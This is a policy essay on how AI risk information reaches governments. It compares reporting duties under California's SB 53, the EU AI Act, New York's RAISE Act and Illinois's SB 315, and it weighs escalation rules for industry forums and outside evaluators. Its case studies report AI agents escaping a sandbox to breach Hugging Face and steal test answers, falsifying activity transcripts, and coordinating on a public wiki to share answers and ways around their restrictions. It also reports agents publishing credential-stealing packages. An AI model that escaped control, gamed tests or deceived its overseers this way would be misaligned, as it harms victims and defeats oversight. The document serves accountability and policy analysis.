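A narrow, clearly written rule would probably deter a company less than it would deter a pilot, because legal advice should make the company less likely to overreact. Danish reporters reported less after a disclosure that the law had always allowed, and Dutch controllers seem to have reported less because of a prosecution that had little to do with confidential reporting. A company's lawyer could read the custodian's rule, see that the latest scandal does not fall under it, and advise the company to keep sharing information.

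The same lawyer could make a vague rule more damaging. A company could stay in the forum and protect itself by reporting "a notable result in cyber testing" without mentioning the power grid, or by waiting to report until its safeguards were ready. Its engineers might want to share everything, but they would need permission.

Such filtering may be hard to detect. The Dutch evaluation compared three unnamed airlines with similar reputations for safety and found that one could send up to twice as many reports per flight as another. The evaluators could not tell whether employees at some airlines reported less or whether the airlines held reports back.

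Repeated dealings also give AI companies a reason to keep sharing. Each company wants warnings from the others, who may stop confiding in a member that contributes nothing. Therapists' patients have no such arrangement with each other. But a company that leaves to punish a custodian for one disclosure can do more damage than any single pilot could do to NASA.

With so few AI companies, it is hard to tell from experience whether passing information on deters reporting. Denmark's authority received enough reports to notice when they fell by half. If an AI forum received ten serious warnings one year and six the next, the cause might be a new escalation rule, better safeguards or chance. The nuclear utilities that belong to INPO are a closer parallel than pilots, since they too are companies with lawyers. They kept INPO after government inspectors began reading every plant evaluation, but that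 doesn't show whether their technicians spoke as freely as before.

### The case against linking sharing to reporting

The Frontier Model Forum objects that companies will share less if sharing can set off reporting duties. It also warns that an overly broad duty may discourage companies from volunteering early warnings, and that uncertainty about the law can hold sharing back. This reasoning is sensible, because a company joins a sharing arrangement to receive useful warnings and reveals information about itself in exchange. If revealing information has worse consequences for the company, it will reveal less.

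How much less companies report depends on what the law already requires them to tell the government. Wei and Heim count China, the European Union, California and South Korea as the jurisdictions that required incident reports about general-purpose AI by November 2025. If a thief steals a model's weights and the developer must already report the theft, a developer that complies loses little when the forum also tells the government. A developer has a lot to lose only if it planned to stay silent or report late, and an escalation rule is meant partly to catch such companies.

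This is a good reply for events that the law covers, but even an honest company might have reason to worry. Suppose its engineers tell the forum on Monday that they suspect a theft, and its official report later says that the company first took the possibility seriously on Thursday. A plaintiff's lawyer who obtained both accounts would use the three-day gap against the company. A cautious company might therefore finish its official report before warning the forum, which would delay the warning to its competitors by several days.

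A custodian can reduce both problems. It could ask the company for a copy of the company's own report and report only if no copy arrives, as auditors do under Section 10A. A use restriction could also bar officials from using the forum's account against the company that supplied it, but would not stop a private lawsuit if it bound only officials.

Neither remedy helps much with the grid model, which the developer may have no duty to report. The Forum's objection is most persuasive in such cases.

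The Forum could start collecting evidence for its prediction now. Its members have been sharing information under a formal agreement since March 2025, and it could record how many warnings they send, how serious the warnings are, and how soon after a discovery they arrive. If a government later imposed an escalation rule, the Forum could compare the figures from before and after.

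## Whom AI law obliges to report, and what it leaves out

How much a custodian's disclosure harms a developer depends partly on what the developer must already tell the government. California and the European Union require developers of the most capable models to report certain dangerous events, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. All four laws put this duty on developers and largely leave out industry forums and outside evaluators, whose confidentiality contracts may also stop them from reporting voluntarily.

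### California

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk has the same thresholds as the House's FRONTIER Act (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage). The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the research organization Institute for Law and AI, notes that a cyberattack of any size doesn't count if a human directs it. A thief who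 closely supervised the grid model while it blacked out a city would therefore fall outside the definition.

Developers do not have to report catastrophic risks as such. They have to report critical safety incidents, which are events of four kinds:

- Someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
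- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. The report need only include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. A large developer, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, can be fined up to $1 million for failing to report.

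If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This rule applies only if the event is already a critical safety incident. In the earlier example of a suspected theft, the grid model's weights have probably left the company, but nobody has been hurt. That is not a critical safety incident, so neither deadline starts, even if the developer expects the thief to attack a grid tomorrow. Deception by a model is the only one of the four kinds of critical safety incident that a developer might have to report before anyone suffers harm.

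Large developers must also send the Office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must do this every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule. The Office must restrict these summaries to staff who need to see them, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request.

The grid result may or may not reach the state this way. The danger in that case comes mainly from theft or early release, and a company could say that neither is a risk of internal use. The developer also decides how thoroughly to assess its models, so the state learns less if the developer does less testing.

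### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluator METR, the safety rules bind any company that has used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver. This computing threshold is a tenth of California's.

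An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Unlike California's law, this definition has no minimum number of victims.

But the definition fits AI models badly. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the drafters wrote it for AI systems, which are products set up for particular uses, and added rules for the underlying models only after ChatGPT appeared. In the rules for systems, "property" seems to mean physical objects. A model that broke into a company's computers and copied its data might therefore not legally count as causing serious harm.

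The Commission has tried to fix this by issuing guidelines that count a serious cybersecurity breach as a serious incident. Its examples include cyberattacks and copying a model's weights out of a secure environment. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but only the Commission enforces these rules, so a company that ignores its interpretation takes a risk.

The deadlines come from a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta has declined to sign the Code and must show compliance another way. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office, so it would have to report the theft of the grid model there, but not to California. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a reasonable suspicion that the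 model caused a death or a disruption of infrastructure is enough to require a report.

The Commission's reporting template calls for much more information than California does. The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and any action the company recommends to the authorities. The company may leave out what it does not yet know. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The complete account includes an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns the company has noticed. These can include data on near misses, though usually as background to an incident that did cause harm.

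Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This protection is much weaker than the one American pilots are promised, because it does not stop the AI Office from using the report to open an investigation.

### New York and Illinois

LegiPlex (2026), a bill-tracking service, dates the final amendments to New York's RAISE Act to March 27, 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word. The main change is the deadline, which gives a developer 72 hours to report after determining that an incident has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The reasonable-belief standard makes it harder for a company to gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services,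 and large developers can face penalties of up to $3 million for each repeat violation.

Illinois's SB 315 also follows California's law closely, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), but it adds a yearly independent third-party audit of large developers. The deadlines and recipients in the table come from Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

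| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Police or another appropriate authority |
| California, SB 53 | Large developer's assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services |
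| EU, Article 55 and Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| EU, Article 55 and Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | Same |
| EU, Article 55 and Code of Practice | Death | 10 days | Same |
| EU, Article 55 and Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Same |
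| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Police or another appropriate authority |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developer's assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another schedule the office accepts | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
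| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |

Almost every trigger in the table is an event that has already hurt someone or damaged something. This makes the rules easy to apply, like NASA's rule about accidents, but it also means officials hear of many dangers late or never.

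### The Hugging Face breach

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for public use, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. It had been internally testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in public products and confined the models to an environment without internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test, apparently without being told to. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test took part in the attack.

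In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the Institute for Law and AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded that the state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report this breach, though most people would expect a reporting law to cover it. Only California's law was in force at the time. The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, which rules out every kind of critical safety incident except deception by a model.

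Whether the models deceived OpenAI is debatable. They bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but they may simply have used every means available. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the models had tried to hide their actions. LawAI's later article on the EU reports that some of them falsified transcripts of their activity, which makes deception much easier to argue.

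The exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably does not apply. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack in a closed environment, and as far as Arnold and Llerena know, it had not planned for an attack on a real company.

The hardest condition to meet is that the deception demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena argue that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the possible harm somewhat, and that stealing test answers is far from mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. A regulator could still reasonably say that the models' conduct demonstrated an increased risk, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers models that evade their developers' control and models that carry out cyberattacks without oversight, and these models had just done both. But the developer decides first whether to report, and its lawyers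 could defend a decision not to.

Another gap is that SB 53 covers only incidents that involve a model above the computing threshold. LawAI notes that public data don't show whether the unreleased model was above it. As training methods become more efficient, dangerous models may increasingly fall below the threshold.

More broadly, Arnold and Llerena object that the law puts investigation before reporting. A company may need a long investigation to find out whether a model deceived it or whether the risk has materially increased, but officials need the report to know there is something to investigate. Even if a report had been mandatory, California would have received a date and a brief summary, but not necessarily an explanation of how OpenAI detected the breach, how long that took, or whether it had seen anything similar before.

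OpenAI reported the breach to the European AI Office, but LawAI doubts this shows that the EU's rules worked. The breach caused no physical damage, so any duty to report it depended on the Commission's nonbinding view that cyber breaches are reportable. It also depended on reading "cyberattacks" to include attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. LawAI makes a reasonable case for that reading, since the Commission's guidelines mention models that copy themselves out of a secure environment, and the Code lists hacking by models among the risks that companies must address.

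The AI Act also applies most clearly to models on the EU market. OpenAI said it never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, went on sale on July 9, after the incident had begun but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. Its involvement probably provided the clearest grounds for applying the Act. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that it did not have to report to Europe. Yet companies often test their most capable models for months before selling them, and may never sell them.

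Other incidents suggest that companies do not always report when the law is unclear. In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain this. The decision to report the Hugging Face attack may also have been easier because the victim had already disclosed it publicly.

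If OpenAI had described the breach to an industry forum in confidence on July 17, the forum's staff would have known for several days whose models had carried it out, while Hugging Face, California and perhaps the AI Office did not. No law in the table would have required the staff to tell anyone.

### What evaluators and industry bodies may do in California

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and to summarize how far these outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model. The legislature therefore knew that evaluators would hold dangerous information, but it did not require them or industry bodies to report any of it.

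The Office of Emergency Services must create a channel through which any member of the public can report a critical safety incident, and an evaluator or a forum's director could presumably use it. The Office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. The channel covers only critical safety incidents, so the forum could not properly use it for the grid result. The law also does not release anyone who uses the channel from a promise of confidentiality.

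SB 53 does release some of a developer's own staff from confidentiality. A frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract that stops a "covered employee" from telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The same protection applies if the employee reports that the developer has violated SB 53. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI concludes that the law does not protect evaluation companies or individual contractors from retaliation, even though developers often hire contractors to test their models for dangers.

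An evaluator might argue that the definition covers its staff, because it refers to "an employee" with certain responsibilities without specifying whose employee, and assessing the risk of critical safety incidents is what its staff do. On that reading, a developer could not use its contract with the evaluator to silence those staff. But the surrounding provisions, such as the requirement that developers post notices in their own workplaces, suggest that the legislature had developers' employees in mind. An evaluator would be unwise to rely on the broader reading before a court accepts it.

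California's general whistleblower law helps employees of some custodians. It bars employers from retaliating against an employee who tells a government agency about what she reasonably believes is a violation of the law. As Kodama and Chen quote it, the statute does not require the violation to be the employer's own. If an analyst at a Californian evaluation company discovers that a client hid a critical safety incident and tells the attorney general, her employer should not be able to fire her for it. But the client can still stop hiring the company, and may be able to sue it for breach of contract.

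If she reports the grid result instead, she probably has no protection, because the general statute protects only reports of violations and the developer has broken no law by building a model that can attack a simulated grid. The custodian's employees are therefore better protected when they report something the developer should already have reported than when they report a danger that no law covers.

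### The European promise not to retaliate

Article 55 imposes no duty on evaluators or industry bodies, but the Code of Practice protects them more than SB 53 does. Signatories promise not to retaliate against "any person" who gives the authorities information about systemic risks from their models, provided the person has reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. The information must come from "work-related activities performed for the Signatory". The Code's examples of retaliation include legal action, which seems to cover a lawsuit to enforce a confidentiality contract.

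An outside evaluator that a developer hires fits this wording quite well. The Code expects developers to have independent evaluators test most new models, so the promise could matter often. An industry forum fits less well, because its staff work for the forum, and receiving one member's warning on behalf of all members would be hard to describe as work performed for that member.

The promise is also part of a voluntary code. If a signatory sued an evaluator despite the promise, the AI Office could treat that as a failure to follow the Code. It is less clear that the evaluator could use the Code as a defense in court, particularly in an American court under an American contract. Since August 2026, people whose employment contracts are governed by EU law have had stronger rights under the EU's whistleblowing directive, but a Californian evaluator with a Californian client would get little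 from them.

### New York's silence and Illinois's auditors

New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, imposes no duty on custodians, and does not limit confidentiality contracts. Like California, New York will let members of the public report critical safety incidents, and its office may decide whether to review those reports.

A contractor may still be better off in New York than in California, because New York's general whistleblower law is broader. LawAI cites New York as an example of a state that protects contractors as well as employees, including those who report dangers to public health or safety when nobody has broken the law. A freelance tester who reported the grid model might therefore have a case against a developer that retaliated. But these laws protect individuals, and most of what a custodian knows belongs to an organization.

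Of the American custodians of AI risk information, the auditors that Illinois will require most resemble financial auditors. From January 2028, every large developer must have an independent third party audit its risks and safeguards each year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the developer publishes a high-level summary of the auditor's report within 30 days and gives the full report to the Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general on request.

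On that account, information passes from the auditor to the developer and only then to the state. This works if officials know when to ask and the developer cooperates. But a yearly report is a poor way to warn of an imminent danger, such as a model that could be stolen within days. The Illinois audits would benefit from a last step like the one in Section 10A, under which the auditor goes to the regulator if the company does not. The Illinois law does restrict contracts that silence people, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this as a protection for covered employees, as in California.

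### Why a duty matters even to a willing custodian

Confidentiality contracts commonly allow disclosures that the law requires. If a statute obliged an evaluator to report an imminent danger, the evaluator could rely on that exception. Without such a duty, the exception does not apply, and an evaluator that wants to warn the government must ask its client's permission or risk a lawsuit. A judge might refuse to enforce the contract on grounds of public policy, but the evaluator would find this out only after making the disclosure.

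A permission to report can solve the same problem only if the legislature makes it override contracts, as SB 53 does for covered employees. Extending that provision to evaluators and industry bodies would be a small change to the text and would leave the decision to report with the custodian. Even without legislation, the custodian and its contributors could write an exception for reporting into their own agreement.

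### Proposed changes

California may soon widen what developers must report. Under Executive Order N-9-26, officials are to recommend changes to SB 53, including a new definition of critical safety incident that covers events like the Hugging Face breach. LawAI has proposed that developers report any theft of unreleased weights, any case in which a model circumvents its developer's controls, and any autonomous cyberattack by a model, whether or not harm results. It chose these events because they are observable, whereas a developer can dispute whether catastrophic risk has materially increased.

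LawAI also proposes that developers report near misses that they consider important to public safety. Large developers would send a quarterly risk report that includes any finding that a model has reached, or is likely to reach, an ability that could pose a catastrophic risk. If a risk rose substantially above the level last reported, they would have 24 hours to update the state.

With these changes, California would probably learn of the grid result without a custodian's help, so a forum that passed it on would usually reveal little. But all these duties would still fall on developers, and LawAI's proposals would not require an evaluator or a forum to tell the state when a developer failed to report.

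Congress has not enacted a reporting law of this kind. The July version of the House's FRONTIER Act would go further than any state law by placing its emergency duty on a third party, the licensed verifier. An industry forum is not a verifier, so the duty would not apply to it.

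## What present holders of AI safety information have agreed to pass on

Current law does not require industry forums or outside evaluators to warn governments about AI risks, so any commitment to do so has to come from their own agreements. They have published a good deal about what information they collect, but almost nothing about when they would pass it on. Some of the most striking evidence about misbehaving models in 2026 came from volunteers who had not promised anyone confidentiality and published what they found.

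### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum's member companies signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Their experts and lawyers had spent about a year working out its scope and legal protections with the Forum, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Sharing is voluntary, so no member has to warn the others. The agreement covers three categories of information.

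| Category | What it covers | The Forum's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards), corrupted training data |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it | Likely attackers, their methods, technical signs of an attack |
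| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, model autonomy |

The model that shut down a simulated power grid has a capability of concern. The large file that left its developer's network over a weekend would count as a threat. An episode like the Hugging Face breach is harder to classify, because the categories describe flaws, attackers and abilities, and the breach was something a model had already done, though "model autonomy" might cover it. The agreement doesn't oblige members to share, so a member could withhold such an episode without arguing that it falls outside the categories.

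The agreement also limits what companies may do with one another's information. In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, including detecting threats, designing safety tests, preparing for incidents and fixing weaknesses in a company's own systems. The list does not include warning a government. The closest permitted use is informing a company's internal policies and "compliance procedures". If a competitor heard about the grid model and thought officials ought to know, it would have trouble finding a permitted use that covered telling them.

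The Forum does not seem to have published the agreement, which may contain an exception that the summary leaves out, such as the common one for disclosures required by law. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, described the details of the agreement's implementation and use as unclear. The Forum's public descriptions include no duty or permission for its staff to alert a government. They explain what information the system covers and how companies may use it, but not what would trigger an alert, who would decide to send it, how soon, or which government would receive it.

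The missing public rule probably doesn't trouble the members, who know what they signed, but it is a bigger problem for officials. If the Forum has told a government nothing about a dangerous model, it could be that no member has reported one, or that the staff know of one but are not allowed to disclose it. A government that assumed the first might put less effort into finding out for itself, much as the NRC cut back its management inspections once INPO was doing similar work.

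Since its founding in 2023, the Frontier Model Forum has said it wants channels to governments as well as between companies. In February 2026, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, safety protocols and information about security flaws. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier companies next, and to build further channels among industry, governments and others "as needed". In May it was still working to "explore appropriate information sharing with government partners". In June Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee that he had joined the Forum because trusted channels would be needed to carry information about capabilities and risks from industry to the public and policymakers. By then the private exchange had existed for more than a year, and the Forum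 had not announced that any government belonged to it.

Building a channel "as needed" is sensible for routine information. But in an emergency, people would still be settling who may call whom, and under what legal protection, while a thief was copying the grid model.

Even a standing channel to a government would not necessarily be an escalation rule. If the contributor had to approve every message, officials would mostly hear what companies were already willing to tell them directly. They might still benefit, because the Forum's staff could combine several companies' reports into one warning with the names removed, which no single company could write. But if the developer of the grid model refused its approval, the channel would carry nothing about that model.

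A newer body might find it easier to adopt an escalation rule. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up an AI safety standards organization without government oversight and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If it collects confidential reports, its founders could write the rule before the first report arrives. NASA's exceptions for crimes and accidents predated the first report it received, so no pilot ever reported to NASA under a broader promise that it later withdrew.

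### Outside evaluators

METR and Apollo Research test frontier models, often for the companies that build them and on terms they negotiate with each client. Neither seems to have published a rule on when it would tell a government about something it learned from a client, or said whether its contracts allow that.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach gives some idea of the terms that holders of this information accept. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, both independent AI safety organizations, to analyze what its agents had done. The two published 91 pages of analysis on August 26, 2026, the same day OpenAI published its own 37-page account. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, when many of the key events took place. METR (2026) describes its findings as preliminary answers to the seven questions "in scope for this investigation",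 and notes that OpenAI redacted some quantitative detail to protect its intellectual property.

Publication on these terms partly served the purpose of an escalation rule, because any official could read a long outside analysis of a breach that state law arguably did not require OpenAI to report. The analysis appeared more than six weeks after the attack began, so although it was fast for a careful investigation, it came far too late to serve as a warning.

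In August, nobody outside OpenAI could have seen what the narrow window left out. The public learned in September that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German website in May and June. The agents' last edits there came about two weeks before the window opened, so METR and Redwood could have answered all seven questions perfectly without discovering the takeover. Whoever sets the scope of an evaluation therefore also decides what the evaluator will have to escalate. OpenAI still had good reason to set limits, since an open-ended inquiry would have taken longer and exposed more of its secrets.

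Suppose an evaluator reading the logs of one week's attack finds a reference to an earlier attack at a different company. Its contract covers only that week. It can tell its client, which may already know, but may not be free to tell the victim or a government. A clause allowing the evaluator to report serious dangers it came across outside the agreed questions would cover this case. The client would still control the scope of the paid work.

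Contracts could also treat publication separately from reporting to governments. A developer can reasonably ask an evaluator to leave figures out of a public document that competitors will read, but it has a weaker case for keeping them from an official bound to secrecy. An evaluator could publish the redacted version and keep the right to give a government the full one, which is close to how Illinois will treat its auditors' reports starting in 2028.

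### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn from a developer's employees as well as its files. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

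The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

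These accounts do not show who is right, because they do not specify what information was involved or what OpenAI had authorized the researchers to share. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as an example of misconduct, and METR is a third party. But an employee whose work includes briefing an evaluator has some authorization to disclose, and the two sides may disagree about its limits. A company that gives an evaluator access needs its staff to respect the agreed terms. If employees may tell the evaluator only what managers have cleared, though, the evaluator will hear the managers' version of events.

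California's SB 53 would probably not help an employee in this position, because METR is neither the state attorney general nor a federal authority. An employee who worries about a model may be on safer legal ground going directly to the attorney general than speaking frankly to an evaluator the company invited in. This is a strange incentive, because the evaluator is usually better able to judge whether the worry is justified.

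The dismissals may make other employees more cautious, whichever account is true. Like the controllers at Schiphol, an AI researcher who reads that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute involving METR may react before learning the details. An evaluator could lower this risk by having the developer state in writing, before the work begins, which employees may speak to the evaluator and about what.

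### The German wiki

From May 24 to June 22, 2026, thousands of OpenAI's AI agents used DSEwiki, a long-dormant German wiki for programmers, to exchange test answers and ways around their restrictions. The people who exposed this had no access to OpenAI's systems and no agreement with the company.

Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader, found the posts in late August. The Next Web reports that they were searching the open web for signs of unauthorized behavior by agents and that nobody had tipped them off. With two colleagues, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, they rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. News reports differ on the number of posts because the researchers gave two totals. They counted roughly 17,000 on DSEwiki and roughly 18,000 across all the sites they had found, according to SiliconANGLE's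 *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

The evidence that the agents were OpenAI's was strong but circumstantial. Some had posted under names such as "OpenAIResearcher", and about 98.5% of the edits came from addresses in Microsoft's cloud. The table combines SiliconANGLE's dates with later announcements and with a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, which begins on a different wiki.

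| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 11 | Agents make test edits on another wiki |
| May 24 | Agents make their first successful edit on DSEwiki |
| June | A volunteer moderator notices and starts deleting the posts |
| June 21 | Someone using OpenAI's network in San Francisco begins to browse the site |
| June 22 | The editing stops |
| Late August | Von Arx and Byrd find the posts |
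| September 4 | The researchers publish their report, and Reuters breaks the story |
| September 5 | OpenAI confirms the incident |
| September 7 | The European Commission confirms that it has received a report from OpenAI |

The researchers made their findings public within about two weeks, and Reuters reported them first. There is no sign that they told a government beforehand, and OpenAI said it had not reviewed their report before publication, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*. OpenAI also objected to the word "hacking".

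Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach, and an OpenAI spokesperson said that the legal team had not discouraged an investigation (The Next Web, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). The visits from OpenAI's network on June 21 suggest that at least one employee knew of the wiki even earlier, more than ten weeks before the public did, but they don't show how much that person understood or told anyone else.

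OpenAI said it had treated the episode as a research matter. It had already described similar misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) in its technical publications, and it regarded the wiki as another instance. The Hugging Face breach had harmed the security of two companies, so it went through the usual procedure for security incidents. OpenAI now said it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents and that it was working with "dozens of government regulatory agencies worldwide", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*.

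The distinction between research and security is real, and European law has the same gap. The agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm, so their conduct does not clearly meet any of the conditions that start a deadline under Article 55. OpenAI reported the incident anyway. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on Monday, September 7, that a report had arrived, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). He would not say when OpenAI had sent it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which cites Reuters.

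The filing date is therefore still unknown. If OpenAI filed before September 4, European officials knew about the wiki before the public did, and the confidential channel worked, though perhaps slowly. If OpenAI filed over the following weekend, it told the regulator only after volunteers had told the public.

American officials had even less information. According to Fortune (2026), New York State Assembly member Alex Bores asked whether OpenAI had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the EU, and whether this proved the need for mandatory requirements.

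The AI Office also knew about the RubyGems attack, which OpenAI did not formally report, and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Other companies may be watching what happens after officials learn of an incident. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission could open formal probes of both companies as early as December 2026, over agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other organizations. Fines could reach 3% of yearly sales. OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, so a cautious lawyer might conclude that reporting offers little protection, though staying silent about the wiki would not have kept it secret.

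Publishing the researchers' report also attracted other volunteers, which a confidential report to a single agency would not have done. Within hours, they were looking for traces of agents elsewhere, and they kept finding new sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

The researchers could publish safely because the agents had already left DSEwiki. If the agents had still been active, a public report might have helped others copy their methods, and telling OpenAI and a government first would have made more sense. Outsiders found the posts only because the agents had written them on a public website. A test in a closed laboratory, such as the one with the simulated grid, leaves nothing for volunteers to find. To learn of such dangers, a government has to rely on the developer, its employees or a custodian.

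### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI published the promised framework on September 16, eleven days after confirming the wiki incident. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers how the company will track, investigate and disclose misalignment, and came with six reports on cases from the previous six months.

OpenAI found all six cases during training or evaluation. In one, an unreleased model wrote itself instructions in its notes to disregard its normal constraints. In another, an agent uploaded files to the internet without asking the user because it needed a web page to cite. The framework covers behavior such as new ways for models to act without authorization, coordinate with other models or evade oversight, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026), an Associated Press story.

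On that description, a case falls within the framework because of the kind of behavior involved, whether or not anyone is hurt. This partly closes the gap that the wiki exposed, but the word "new" could reopen it. OpenAI had considered the wiki another example of misalignment it had already documented. If only new kinds of misbehavior qualify, a company that took this view in June could have left the wiki out. A test of novelty alone would miss the scale of the episode, which was what made it alarming.

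Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, called the framework a step in the right direction but noted that the process "remains internal and voluntary". OpenAI still decides what to investigate and whether it qualifies. Governments also receive its reports at the same time as everyone else. That suits research findings, but a company could hardly publish details of a model that can attack power grids.

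The framework could nonetheless make a custodian's position easier. Once a developer has promised to publish instances of a certain kind of behavior, an evaluator that reports one to a government reveals little that the developer could rightly expect to stay secret. The evaluator's contract might still forbid the disclosure, but the developer would find it harder to justify objecting.

### What developers have promised to tell governments

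Some developers have also promised to notify governments themselves. The Future of Life Institute compared these promises in late 2025. Companies revise such policies often, so the wording may have changed since.

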